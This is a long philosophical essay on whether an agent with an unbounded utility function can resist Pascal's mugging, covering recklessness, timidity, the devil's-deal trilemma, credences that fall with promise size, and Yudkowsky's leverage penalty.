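# Can an Unbounded Utility Function Be Made Immune to Pascal's Mugging Within Expected Utility Theory?

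## What is Pascal's mugging, and what would count as immunity to it?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment about rational choice under uncertainty. A stranger asks for a small sum and promises something of enormous value in return. He is almost certainly lying. But if an agent maximises expected utility, weighing the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, and there is no limit to how much utility an outcome can have, the stranger seems able to name a reward so large that paying him is the better choice. Most people find that conclusion absurd, but it is harder to say which step of the reasoning is wrong, because maximising expected utility is the orthodox rule of rational choice. The question is whether an agent can follow that rule, set no upper limit on utility, and still refuse to pay.

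### The two original muggers

The name comes from *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. In the post, a mugger says that unless he is given five dollars, he will use magic powers from outside our world to run a computer program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers, and each added arrow makes the number vastly larger. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below it.

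Yudkowsky chose 3↑↑↑↑3 because it is vast but takes only a few symbols to write. He had in mind Solomonoff induction, a formal rule that gives a hypothesis a lower starting probability if the shortest computer program that expresses it is longer. Under such a rule, adding a symbol or two to a threat's description can make the threat enormously larger, so the stakes rise much faster than the probability falls. He granted that "magic powers" would take a long program to spell out, which makes the mugger's story far less probable than the plain English suggests. But this hardly matters, because 3↑↑↑↑3 multiplied by a decimal with as many zeros as the Bible has letters before its first 1 is still roughly 3↑↑↑↑3. A person would dismiss the mugger, but Yudkowsky worried about an artificial intelligence that simply did the calculation. He had no satisfactory answer, and wrote that he would rather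 doubt his grasp of rationality than pay.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, recast the puzzle as a three-page dialogue in the philosophy journal *Analysis*. In his version, the mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to return tomorrow with double the value of Pascal's wallet, or ten times its value, if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal puts the chance that he would keep such a promise at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the value. Pascal still refuses, because the wallet holds 10 livres and he doubts that the mugger even has 20,000. At this stage, Pascal thinks the mugger is less likely to keep his promise when the promised amount is larger.

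The mugger gets round this by changing what he offers and the order in which he asks. He claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, able to grant any finite amount of good. Pascal gives that one chance in a quadrillion. The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will also use them to keep any promise he might make tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger names the reward only after hearing this answer. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, which they call 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would make the deal exactly fair, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal can't object that this promise is too big to believe, because he has already given a single probability for every promise. His expected gain is 100 Utils and the 10 livres are worth only 1, so he hands over his wallet.

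Both stories borrow from Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is eternal happiness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* explains, the wager gives salvation infinite utility. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is still infinity, so betting on God has infinite expected utility whether the probability is one half or one in a quadrillion. The muggings involve only finite quantities. When Bostrom's Pascal pleads confusion about infinity, the mugger assures him that his own powers are strictly finite. Some familiar objections to the wager therefore don't carry over. One is that infinite utility makes no sense. Another, which Yudkowsky observed, is that there are many possible gods whose infinite rewards cancel out. Finite stakes need not cancel, because if two tiny probabilities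 differ at all, and 3↑↑↑↑3 lives depend on each, the difference between them outweighs everything else.

### Expected utility and the axioms behind it

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. A prospect is an option whose possible outcomes each have a probability, and its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a coin game costs $1 to enter and pays $3 on heads and nothing on tails, and each dollar gained or lost changes the player's utility by one unit. Heads leaves the player $2 up and tails $1 down, so the expected utility of playing is (½ × 2) + (½ × −1) = ½. Not playing has an expected utility of 0, so the player should play. If the prize were $2, playing would also have an expected utility of 0, and either choice would be acceptable.

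The best-known argument for ranking options by an average is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It assumes that an agent's preferences among prospects meet four conditions, or axioms. Completeness requires that, given any two prospects, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. Transitivity requires that if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it ranks C at least as high as A.

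The continuity axiom requires that if an agent prefers C to B and B to A, there is some probability, strictly between 0 and 1, at which it is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that yields C with that probability and A otherwise. It follows that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every risk of it, however small, for a modest gain. People often resist this conclusion when A is death and the gain is $10, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. An infinitely good outcome violates the axiom, since the agent would prefer any chance of it, however slim, to any finite good. The wager and the mugging also differ in this respect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) treats infinitely valuable outcomes and finite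 outcomes of unbounded value as two separate difficulties for the theory.

Independence is the condition that mixing two prospects with the same third one does not change how an agent ranks them. The agent ranks A at least as high as B if and only if it ranks "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as high as "B with probability p, otherwise C", for every C and every p above zero. Many people violate this condition. The economist Maurice Allais devised the classic example in the 1950s. The encyclopedia gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets. One option pays $2,400 whichever ticket comes up. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. If both options are changed so that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing, many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Independence rules out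 this switch because the change was the same for both options. Some philosophers conclude that these people are irrational, others that the axiom is too strong.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when the agent can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. In the encyclopedia's example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have a utility of ¾. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative distances between utilities are not. This form of the theorem covers a finite set of outcomes.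 Prospects with infinitely many outcomes, such as the St Petersburg game with its endlessly doubling prizes, raise further difficulties.

### Utility, value and limits

The theorem derives a utility function from an agent's preferences, but it does not show that utility equals value, in the sense of how good an outcome is. Suppose the value of a rescue is the number of lives it saves. An agent may satisfy every axiom while its utility is the square root of that number. Such an agent is risk-averse. It would choose to save 100 lives for certain over a one-in-ten chance of saving 2,500, because the first option has a utility of 10 and the second has an expected utility of 5, even though the gamble saves 250 lives on average. Philosophers disagree about whether utility measures anything real, such as strength of desire, or is only a convenient summary of preferences. On either view, believing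 that value is unbounded does not commit a person to an unbounded utility function.

A utility function is unbounded above if, for every number, some finite outcome has a higher utility. No single outcome needs infinite utility. Bostrom's Pascal has an unbounded function because he counts 2,000 happy days as twice as good as 1,000, and so on without end. The square-root agent's utility grows more and more slowly but eventually passes every number, so ordinary risk aversion is not enough to create a limit. An example of a bounded function is n/(n + 10,000), where n is the number of happy days. It gives 10,000 days a utility of 0.5 and 90,000 days a utility of 0.9. Each further day adds something, but the total never reaches 1.

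With these pieces in place, the mugger's argument comes down to one inequality. Let p be the agent's credence, its own degree of belief, that paying will bring the promised reward. Let U be the utility of the reward and c the utility of the money. The agent pays when

p × U > c.

In Bostrom's dialogue, p is one in 10 quadrillion, U is 1,000 quadrillion and c is 1. The mugger needs a U greater than c/p, which is finite whenever p is above zero. If p stays fixed as he raises his offer, and utility has no upper limit, he can always offer a large enough U. (The inequality assumes that refusing has no chance of bringing the reward. If it has some chance, p should be the amount by which paying raises the probability.) The argument doesn't require utility to be proportional to the number of happy days, and Bostrom's mugger remarks that Pascal's indifference to risk merely makes things easier.

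### Three grades of immunity

An agent could be immune to Pascal's mugging in several senses. The weakest is immunity to offers, which means that the agent, given its actual credences, would reject every promise the mugger could make. Bostrom's Pascal would have been immune in this sense if he had continued as he began, giving larger promises so much less credence that p × U never reached the value of his wallet. This immunity depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its utilities.

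Immunity to gambles concerns choices where the probabilities are stated in advance, so it doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. An agent lacks this immunity if it is reckless, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) define the term in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. An agent is reckless if, for any finite payoff, no matter how good, and any positive probability, no matter how tiny, it prefers some larger finite payoff at that probability to the first payoff for certain. Offered a hundred more years of happy life, such an agent would give them up for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a long enough life, and so would almost certainly die at once. An agent is immune if there is at least one sure payoff and one positive probability for which no finite prize is large enough to make it prefer the gamble.

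Continuity does not provide this immunity. It guarantees that for any given prize, there is a chance of winning so small that the agent would rather keep what it has. But the agent can still be reckless, meaning that for any given chance, however small, some prize is large enough to tempt it. The mugger can exploit such an agent by naming the prize after the chance is fixed.

An agent can be immune to offers without being immune to gambles, and vice versa. A man who believes no stranger's promise may still stake everything on a lottery whose tiny odds he has checked himself. Conversely, an agent whose utility can never exceed 100 quintillion Utils is not reckless, because it would never swap a sure half of that maximum for a one-in-four chance of anything. But if it gives the mugger's promise Pascal's credence of one in 10 quadrillion, a promise close to the maximum is worth about 10,000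 Utils to it, so it hands over the wallet.

Immunity to shifts is more demanding. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that real choices are seldom between a certainty and a long shot. A voter's candidate already has some chance of winning, and a vote raises it slightly. Staying at home to watch television makes the evening a little better whoever wins. In a simple case with the same structure, an agent has a 49.9999% chance of a million units of value, and otherwise gets nothing. The agent can either add one unit to whatever happens, for an expected value of 500,000, or raise its chance of the million to 50.0001%, for an expected value of 500,001. Neither outcome is improbable, but the change in probability is only two in a million. Tarsney thinks that anyone who dislikes trading a sure gain for a two-in-a-million chance of a fortune will dislike this trade as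 well. An agent is immune to shifts if there is some sure improvement, perhaps twenty extra years of happy life for somebody, and some small probability, such that the agent always prefers the improvement to moving that much probability from one outcome to another, however much the outcomes differ in value and whatever their initial odds. (Tarsney makes an exception for outcomes so good that the agent would not care to improve on them.) The choice between a certainty and a long shot is then the special case in which the large prize starts with no chance of occurring.

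Much of the disagreement about Pascal's mugging comes from conflating these grades. The vocabulary adds to the confusion because, as Beckstead and Thomas note, writers have used "fanaticism", the more common word for recklessness, for several distinct conditions. Wilkinson, in *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing*, reads Bostrom's dialogue as a reduction to absurdity of all fanatical views about an agent's own good. On that reading, the dialogue is about gambles. Someone who answers that Pascal should never have believed the mugger is talking about offers, and may be right without answering the point about gambles. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* is set in a present-day pub, where the mugger wants a pint and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it. This version is closer to a problem about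 shifts, and replying that Operators of the Seventh Dimension do not exist does little to answer it.

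## Does an unbounded utility function force the agent to pay?

An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless if and only if its utility function has no upper limit. Beckstead and Thomas prove one direction in a footnote and remark that the other is similar. If getting nothing has utility 0, then a gamble that gives a prize of utility U with probability p, and nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of p × U.

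If utility is unbounded above, the agent is reckless, and the proof uses the mugger's reasoning. For any sure payoff with utility u and any probability p greater than zero, some finite prize has a utility greater than u/p, so the agent prefers a chance p of that prize to the sure payoff.

For the converse, suppose the agent is reckless. Choose a sure payoff with positive utility u, and any number M greater than u. Let p be u/M, which lies between 0 and 1. Because the agent is reckless, it prefers a chance p of some finite prize to the sure payoff. If that prize has utility U, then p × U > u, so U > u/p = M. Since M can be arbitrarily large, utility has no upper limit.

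An agent that maximises expected utility with an unbounded utility function therefore cannot be immune to gambles. It also cannot be immune to shifts, because gambles are a kind of shift. The proof does not rule out immunity to offers, because it holds the probability fixed while the prize grows, and an agent's credence in the mugger's promises may change as the promised prize grows. So an unbounded utility function does not by itself force the agent to pay the mugger.

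This result affects many moral theories. On the most natural reading of utilitarianism, improving a million lives by a given amount is a million times as good as improving one, and the same proportion holds for any number of lives. Beckstead and Thomas add that giving priority to the badly off, or also caring about equality, does not automatically put a limit on total value. Anyone who holds such a view and ranks prospects by expected value is reckless about lives.

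Losses work the same way. An agent is negatively reckless if it would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid any risk, however small, of a sufficiently longer period. Under expected utility theory, this is equivalent to having no lower limit on utility. Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat, so an upper limit alone would not protect an agent from him. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower limit especially hard to believe, since another year of misery seems no less bad after many others.

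### Diminishing returns only raise the mugger's offer

An agent can be far more risk-averse than the one that takes square roots and still have unbounded utility. Suppose its utility is the base-10 logarithm of one more than the number of happy days it gets. Zero days give a utility of 0, 9 days give 1, 99 days give 2 and 999 days give 3. Each further unit takes ten times as many days as the one before. Such an agent would prefer 99 days for certain to an even chance of 9,000.

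The mugger asks for 9 happy days, which are worth one unit of utility, and the agent assigns a fixed one-in-a-trillion chance that he will keep his promise. To make the deal attractive, he must promise a reward worth more than a trillion units. If utility were proportional to days, just over 9 trillion days would be enough. With logarithmic utility, he must promise a number of days about a trillion digits long.

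The mugger can write a large enough number in four symbols, using the arrow notation Yudkowsky uses. The number 3↑↑4 is a tower of four threes and has about 3.6 trillion digits. If utility is the base-10 logarithm of the number of happy days, that many days have a utility of about 3.6 trillion. A one-in-a-trillion chance of them is then worth about 3.6 units, so the agent pays. An agent that took the logarithm twice would refuse an offer of 3↑↑4 days but pay for 3↑↑5.

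The function n/(n + 10,000), by contrast, always stays below 1, so at odds of one in a trillion, no promise can be worth more than a trillionth of a unit to an agent that uses it. The 9 days are worth about 0.0009 units, so the agent keeps them whatever the mugger promises. It would agree only if he asked for less than a thousandth of a second of happy life.

### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas argue that the difficulty of valuing ever larger prizes without chasing tiny chances of them extends beyond expected utility theory. In their central example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and keeps multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999 with each new offer.

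| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks favorable because it offers ten times as much life for a 0.1% reduction in the chance of getting it. But someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, which retells the story, adds that this person could have stopped at ten billion years, with a better than 99% chance of living that long.

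The agent whose utility is proportional to years of life takes every trade, because each one multiplies its expected utility by 9.99. The logarithmic agent gains only about one unit of utility each time the prize grows tenfold, so it stops after roughly a thousand trades, when its chance of survival is about 37%. But if the devil multiplies the number of zeros by ten instead of the number of years, each trade increases the prize's utility about tenfold, and the logarithmic agent starts accepting again.

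The agent with the levelling utility function stops after five trades, with a 99.5% chance of living 100,000 years. Those years have a utility of about 0.9997, and nothing can have a utility above 1. Cutting the probability by another 0.1% would lower expected utility by more than any longer life could raise it, so the agent will refuse the next trade however many years it offers.

Beckstead and Thomas call this last attitude timid. On a timid theory, some slight decreases in probability are too great for any prize to make up for. More exactly, however strict the standard for "slight", there are a finite payoff x and positive probabilities p and q, with q slightly below p, such that a chance p of x is no worse than a chance q of any finite payoff. Under expected utility theory, an agent is timid if and only if its utility is bounded above. An agent with unbounded utility cannot be timid,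 because for any x, p and q, some prize has more than p/q times the utility of x.

### Why the argument doesn't need expected utility

The general result is that every way of ranking prospects is timid, reckless or non-transitive. To see why, suppose a ranking is transitive and not timid. Take any certain payoff x and any target probability, such as one in a trillion.

A list of probabilities can descend from 1 to the target, here one in a trillion, in small steps. If each step is a 0.1% reduction, about 27,600 steps are enough. Because the ranking is not timid, some payoff larger than x makes the second prospect on the list better than x for certain. A still larger payoff makes the third prospect better than the second, and so on down the list. By transitivity, the last prospect, a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast but finite payoff, is better than x for certain. The same argument works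 for any x and any target, so the ranking is reckless.

Beckstead and Thomas assume that the numbers close to any given probability include a whole interval around it. This prevents the steps from getting smaller and smaller so that the probability approaches some value without ever falling below it. Once the probability is near that value, one slight decrease reaches it and another passes it.

This proof doesn't use utilities, averages or the independence axiom, so any theory that replaces expected utility theory must still be timid or non-transitive to avoid recklessness. Some well-known alternatives are neither. For instance, an agent that follows risk-weighted expected utility theory can give unlikely prizes less weight than their probability, but it is still reckless if its utility is unbounded.

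Transitivity links the separate trades. In *Summary*, a short account of the paper, Francis explains how this works for someone who can take any number of the devil's tickets. One ticket is better than none and two are better than one, so two are better than none. Three are better than two, so three are better than none, and so on up to 50,000. Someone who rejects transitivity can approve of every trade and still think the last prospect is worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas do not pursue this option. Francis finds it unattractive, asking how the last deal could fail to be better than the first if the deals keep getting better.

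Rejecting transitivity would also be poor protection in practice. It might help against a mugger who makes one enormous offer, because the agent could compare that offer directly with keeping its money. But it would not help against the devil, because an agent that judges each trade separately and likes every one still ends up with the last ticket. If it also prefers the first ticket to the last, it will swap back, and the devil can repeat the whole series of trades.

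### Can an opponent simply refuse a trade?

The remaining option is to accept timidity. Tarsney acknowledges that an opponent of recklessness can always deny that every slight extra risk is worth taking for a large enough reward, citing Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024). This reply is consistent, and it does not require general caution, since the agent with the levelling utility function took five of the devil's trades before refusing one.

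This position seems reasonable when the prize is years of one's own life, since a person might think that after 100,000 years there is little left to gain. Francis makes it harder to defend by changing the prize, so that each ticket saves ten times as many lives as the one before. The expected number of lives saved then grows almost tenfold with every ticket. A timid agent must still refuse at some point, even though the people the next ticket could save matter no less than the others. Timid views have other problems, including a strange sensitivity to what happens in distant galaxies.

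The agent also has to say where the trades stop being worthwhile. In similar puzzles that trade the length of a life against its quality, one can argue that a difference in degree eventually becomes a difference in kind. But Beckstead and Thomas note that probability has a well-understood numerical structure, with no natural boundary between high and low. A timid agent might answer that the stopping point is vague, and they mention vagueness as a general response to arguments of this form. The agent would then not have to name the exact trade that goes too far, but it would still be timid, because it would still reject some trade wherever the boundary lies.

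The trilemma does not settle which intuition to give up. Someone who is surer that each trade is an improvement than that the final ticket is bad can use it to argue for recklessness, while someone who is surer that the final ticket is bad can conclude that at least one of the trades was a mistake. Tarsney thinks the trilemma weakens any presumption against recklessness based on intuition, because avoiding recklessness has counterintuitive results too.

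Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give the intuition against recklessness. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, begins with a donor who can give $2,000 either to a bednet charity, which would certainly prevent one death from malaria, or to a long shot. He argues that fanaticism, his term for recklessness, is highly plausible compared with what follows from rejecting it. Some defenders of this view also warn that people reason badly about tiny probabilities. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, accepts this warning about first impressions but argues that convictions against fanaticism grow stronger with reflection. If he is right, pointing out a few cognitive biases is not enough to dismiss those convictions.

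Other arguments for recklessness don't depend on the appeal of the devil's trades. Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* describes a volcano that threatens two islands, one with a single inhabitant and the other with four. A rescue boat is certain to reach the small island if it heads there, but has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one, and it cannot visit both. Suppose the captain knows who the five people are but not who is where, and each is equally likely to be the one on the small island. If the boat heads for the small island, each person has a 1/5 chance of rescue. If it heads for the large island, each has a 4/5 chance of being there and a 1/3 chance of rescue if so, which makes 4/15. This is more than 1/5, so everyone has a better chance of rescue if the boat heads for the large island.

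Now suppose the captain learns who is on which island. Kowalczyk argues that this should make no difference, because it does not matter which people survive. In general, if the small island has n people, the large one has m, and the chance of reaching the large one is p, heading for it gives everyone a better chance of survival whenever p × m is greater than n. However small p is, some m is large enough, so the argument leads to recklessness about saving lives.

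No individual in this example has to give up a likely benefit for an unlikely larger one, so an opponent cannot answer the argument by rejecting such trades. An agent whose utility levels off as more lives are saved will sometimes choose the small island even when every person involved would have a better chance under the other choice. An opponent could still reject the argument's assumptions of transitivity and impartiality between the people saved, and Kowalczyk acknowledges that related arguments face serious problems when there are infinitely many possible people.

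### Trusting the odds

The agent accepts the probabilities given in the devil and volcano cases, but a mugger has to persuade his victim that his are right. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that doubt may explain some of the resistance to recklessness, since people naturally start to wonder whether their evidence is reliable or someone is tricking them when the stakes are huge and the odds minute. Reckless behaviour might be reasonable after all in an artificially clear case without those doubts.

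Kowalczyk gives a numerical version of this idea, in which a reliable expert says that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. The expected number of lives saved is 1.25, which is better than saving one life for certain. But even a good expert's estimate has a margin of error. If that margin is 1 in 100 quadrillion in either direction, the expected number could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. Kowalczyk concludes that a rational person should be quite unsure whether the donation is better, even if fanaticism is true.

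That uncertainty explains hesitation but gives an expected utility maximiser no reason to refuse. If errors in both directions are equally likely, and utility is proportional to lives saved, the expected number of lives saved is still 1.25 and the agent should donate. To justify refusing, the agent must think the true probability is likely to be lower than the stated one. If a mugger can keep raising the reward he promises, the agent must also lower its probability estimate further as he does.

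## Can belief in the promise fall as fast as the promise grows?

A stranger's promise usually becomes harder to believe as he promises more. This gives an agent with unbounded utility a possible defence, provided that its credence falls fast enough. Number the mugger's possible promises 1, 2, 3 and so on, from smallest to largest. Let U(n) be the utility of promise n, and p(n) the agent's credence that paying will bring the reward, given that he has named that promise. With c again the utility of what he asks for, the agent is immune to his offers exactly when

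p(n) × U(n) < c for every n.

The relevant credence is the one the agent holds after hearing the offer, because that is when it must decide.

Some agents with unbounded utility meet this condition. Suppose promise n is worth 2^n Utils and the agent's credence in it is 1/4^n. The product is then 1/2^n, which shrinks as the promises grow.

| Promise | Utility in Utils | Credence | Expected utility in Utils |
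|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 in a million | about 0.001 |
| 60 | about 10^18 | about 1 in 10^36 | about 10^-18 |

Promise 60 is roughly the thousand quadrillion happy days that Bostrom's mugger offered. If the wallet is worth 1 Util, this agent keeps it whatever the mugger says, even though the agent's utility is unbounded and it gives every promise some credence. The agent is still reckless, as is every expected utility maximiser with unbounded utility.

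An upper limit on the product protects the agent only if the limit is no higher than the price. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) proposed an "Anti-Mugging Axiom" that required only some limit. Another replied that if the limit were equivalent to twenty happy years of life, muggers could keep robbing the agent until it was close to starving.

### What the number reveals about the mugger

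Bostrom's Pascal breaks the condition by giving the same credence to every promise before he hears any of them. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compares his position to going first in a game where two players each name a number and the higher number wins, which few people would agree to do. Baumann would instead let the credence depend on the amount promised. The LessWrong post rejects this remedy on the grounds that the mugger uses the same magic to produce any reward. If Pascal doubts whether the magic exists, a bigger promise should not increase that doubt.

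A commenter on the same post replied with the example of a card trick. Suppose Pascal gives a chance of 1 in 10^30 that the mugger has magical powers and will keep any promise he makes. If the mugger then promises only to do an easy card trick, Pascal should think the mugger will probably do it. Pascal chose the original figure before hearing the promise, and learning what the mugger has promised gives him new information. The post's author objected that a card trick needs no magic, so the example doesn't show that credence in a magical reward should depend on its size.

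The size of the promise can be evidence about whether the mugger is genuine, even if the same magic could fulfil any promise. Suppose genuine Operators of the Seventh Dimension make promise n with probability 7/8^n, while liars make it with probability 1/2^n. Hearing promise n then multiplies the odds that the mugger is genuine by 7/4^n, which falls faster than a utility of 2^n rises. Pascal could therefore be sure that a genuine Operator can grant anything and still doubt that someone who makes a very large promise is one.

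Those frequencies are hard to justify. Liars have a motive to exaggerate, since a large promise is as easy to make as a small one. But an Operator who can grant any reward without effort has no obvious reason to offer small ones either. Ordinary experience with liars supports some fall in credence as promises grow, but it provides little evidence about how fast credence should keep falling for numbers that nobody has ever promised.

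*Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an online essay, argues that credence should fall exactly in proportion to the reward. If it falls faster, a mugger who fails to get $20 for one large promise might succeed by asking for a penny 2,000 times, with a small promise each time. The agent would accept every small deal and refuse the large one, although the total sums are the same. This objection is weak because the sums are the same only if the mugger keeps his word. A person can reasonably trust a stranger with a penny and a modest promise but not with $20 and an extravagant one, so an expected utility maximiser has no reason to treat the two arrangements as equivalent.

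### Two defences that fail

It might seem that the agent is safe if, before it meets the mugger, the encounter has a finite expected utility. Suppose that promise n is worth 4^n Utils and the agent's credence in it is n/4^n, so the promise has an expected utility of n once the mugger has made it. Suppose also that the agent thinks he will make promise n with probability 1/2^n. Before the meeting, the expected reward from paying whatever he says is

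1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2.

If the wallet is worth 10 Utils, the agent would refuse to commit to paying no matter which promise the mugger makes. But if he makes promise 11, paying has an expected utility of 11 Utils, so the agent hands over the wallet. Promise 1,000 would be worth 1,000 Utils to the agent. The large promises added little to the sum only because the agent thought the mugger was unlikely to make them, and the mugger chooses which promise to make. Planning ahead doesn't help either, because the plan with the highest expected utility is to refuse promises 1 to 10 and accept all the others, for an average gain of 1/512 of a Util.

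An agent that is unsure how fast its credence should fall can also be mugged. Suppose the earlier agent, whose credence in promise n is 1/4^n, gives a one-in-a-trillion chance to a rival theory of muggers, on which the right credence is 1/n². Promise n is still worth 2^n Utils, and the wallet is worth 1. (Assume that the two theories agree about how often muggers make each promise, so that hearing a promise does not favour either theory.) The agent's overall credence in promise n is then at least 1/n² divided by a trillion. Promise 52 is worth about 4.5 quadrillion Utils, so its expected utility is about 1.7, which is more than the wallet is worth, and the agent pays. If the agent trusts the rival theory a trillion times less, the mugger only has to go up to promise 93.

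For large enough promises, the theory on which credence falls most slowly determines what the agent does, provided the agent takes that theory at all seriously. So it is not enough to argue that credences probably fall fast enough. The agent must rule out every theory on which they fall too slowly, or have some reason to trust those theories less and less as the promises grow.

### The leverage penalty

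Simplicity does not supply such a reason, because huge numbers can have short descriptions. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), a hypothesis 332 binary digits (bits) long has a starting probability of about 1 in 10^100, which is low enough to cancel a promise of a googol (10^100) lives. To cancel a promise of a googolplex lives, which is 1 followed by a googol zeros, a hypothesis would have to be more than a googol bits long. Yudkowsky adds that the reward in Bostrom's dialogue is too small to cause this problem, because he would put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below 1 in 10^18.

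The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different reason for disbelief in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post. If one person decides the fate of X others, only one of those X + 1 people is in control. Someone with no idea which of them they are should put the chance of being that person at 1/(X + 1). Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. His looser version allows up to ten people to share responsibility for an outcome and up to ten such decisions to affect each person's fate. The chance is then at most 100/X. In both versions, the credence falls as fast as the number of lives rises.

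This penalty is attractive because it comes from counting. It assumes only that people cannot all have sole control over one another, not that large effects are rare in nature. But under this penalty, credence falls no faster than the promise grows, so the expected number of lives saved levels off without shrinking to zero. An agent that gives a credence of exactly 1/X to a promise to save X lives expects to save one life for five dollars, which *Pascal's Muggle* describes as a pretty good bargain. In the same exchange, the agent negotiates the mugger down to a penny for 1/500 of the lives and is satisfied. There are also infinitely many possible promises, each worth one expected life, so their sum is infinite.

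Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the older penalty for complexity. If the mugger's story takes 332 bits to specify, the expected number of lives saved starts at about 10^-100, however many he promises. His telling the story may raise that figure, but even if only one stranger in a billion tells such a story falsely, hearing it multiplies the odds by at most a billion. The agent can then refuse every promise made without further evidence. This is the most developed proposal for meeting the condition with unbounded utility, at least when utility is proportional to lives saved.

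### Pascal's Muggle

Yudkowsky raises a serious objection to his own proposal. In his story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives, and the victim refuses because the chance of being in a position to save so many is about one in a googolplex. The mugger's clothes then turn into robes filled with tiny galaxies, and a fiery gap opens in the sky that other people in the street can also see. The victim now believes that the mugger has extraordinary powers, but still not that he will save a googolplex lives. Overcoming odds of a googolplex to one would take more than a googol bits of evidence. The victim's senses could never supply that much, and a random malfunction of the brain would always be a likelier explanation for anything the victim perceived.

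A few days later, a colleague of the victim finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. People alive now could prevent this by destroying civilisation, so they could affect a googolplex lives. The victim concludes that the equations must be false. This case is more damaging than the portal because the colleague asks for nothing and has the kind of evidence that physicists normally accept.

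The penalty does not always have this effect. Yudkowsky estimates that the reachable universe could contain 10^80 future centuries of life, and that about a hundred billion humans have lived so far. The chance of being among the few who can affect all those later lives is then about 1 in 10^68. Overcoming these odds takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and looking around a room on Earth provides far more. The penalty becomes impossible to overcome only when the stakes are vastly greater.

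The agent's behaviour is also more sensible than its beliefs. Suppose the portal is a billion times more likely to appear if the mugger is telling the truth. The agent's credence then rises from 1/X to about a billion divided by X. With X lives at stake, paying saves about a billion lives in expectation, whatever X is, so the agent pays. Its decision depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the size of the promise. Yudkowsky finds it unsatisfactory that the agent hands over the five dollars while still almost certain that the mugger is lying. The complexity penalty would reduce the billion, but better evidence could offset this.

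The mugger's words alone can't persuade this agent to pay, but a demonstration of his powers could. That seems to be the right kind of immunity, since few people would think it absurd to risk five dollars after seeing him open the sky.

### Does the penalty cover Bostrom's mugger?

Bostrom's mugger promises all the happy days to Pascal himself. Pascal would control only his own life, as most people do, so the number of people affected gives him no reason to lower his credence as the number of days rises.

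*Pascal's Muggle* also describes a version of the penalty that counts causal nodes, the points in a network of causes and effects. In a finite network, very few nodes can have sole control over an enormous number of others. A life of 10^18 days contains at least 10^18 nodes, and in Bostrom's story they all depend on one decision in an alley.

But Pascal knows that he is in the alley, not in the quadrillionth year of a magical life. For the number of days to count against the promise, he has to reason that if his life were that long, finding himself so near its beginning would be a remarkable coincidence. This resembles the highly controversial doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity probably won't last much longer because it would otherwise be surprising to find ourselves so early in its history.

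The same difficulty affects promises and threats about other people. A commenter on the 2007 post imagined a mugger who says his victims will all know they are powerless. An agent who knows the decision is its own can then be sure it is not a victim, and the penalty still applies only if the agent reasons as in the doomsday argument. Another commenter replaced the people with an even larger number of pigs on a factory farm. The agent knows it is not a pig, so counting how few humans can control other humans does not make the threat less likely.

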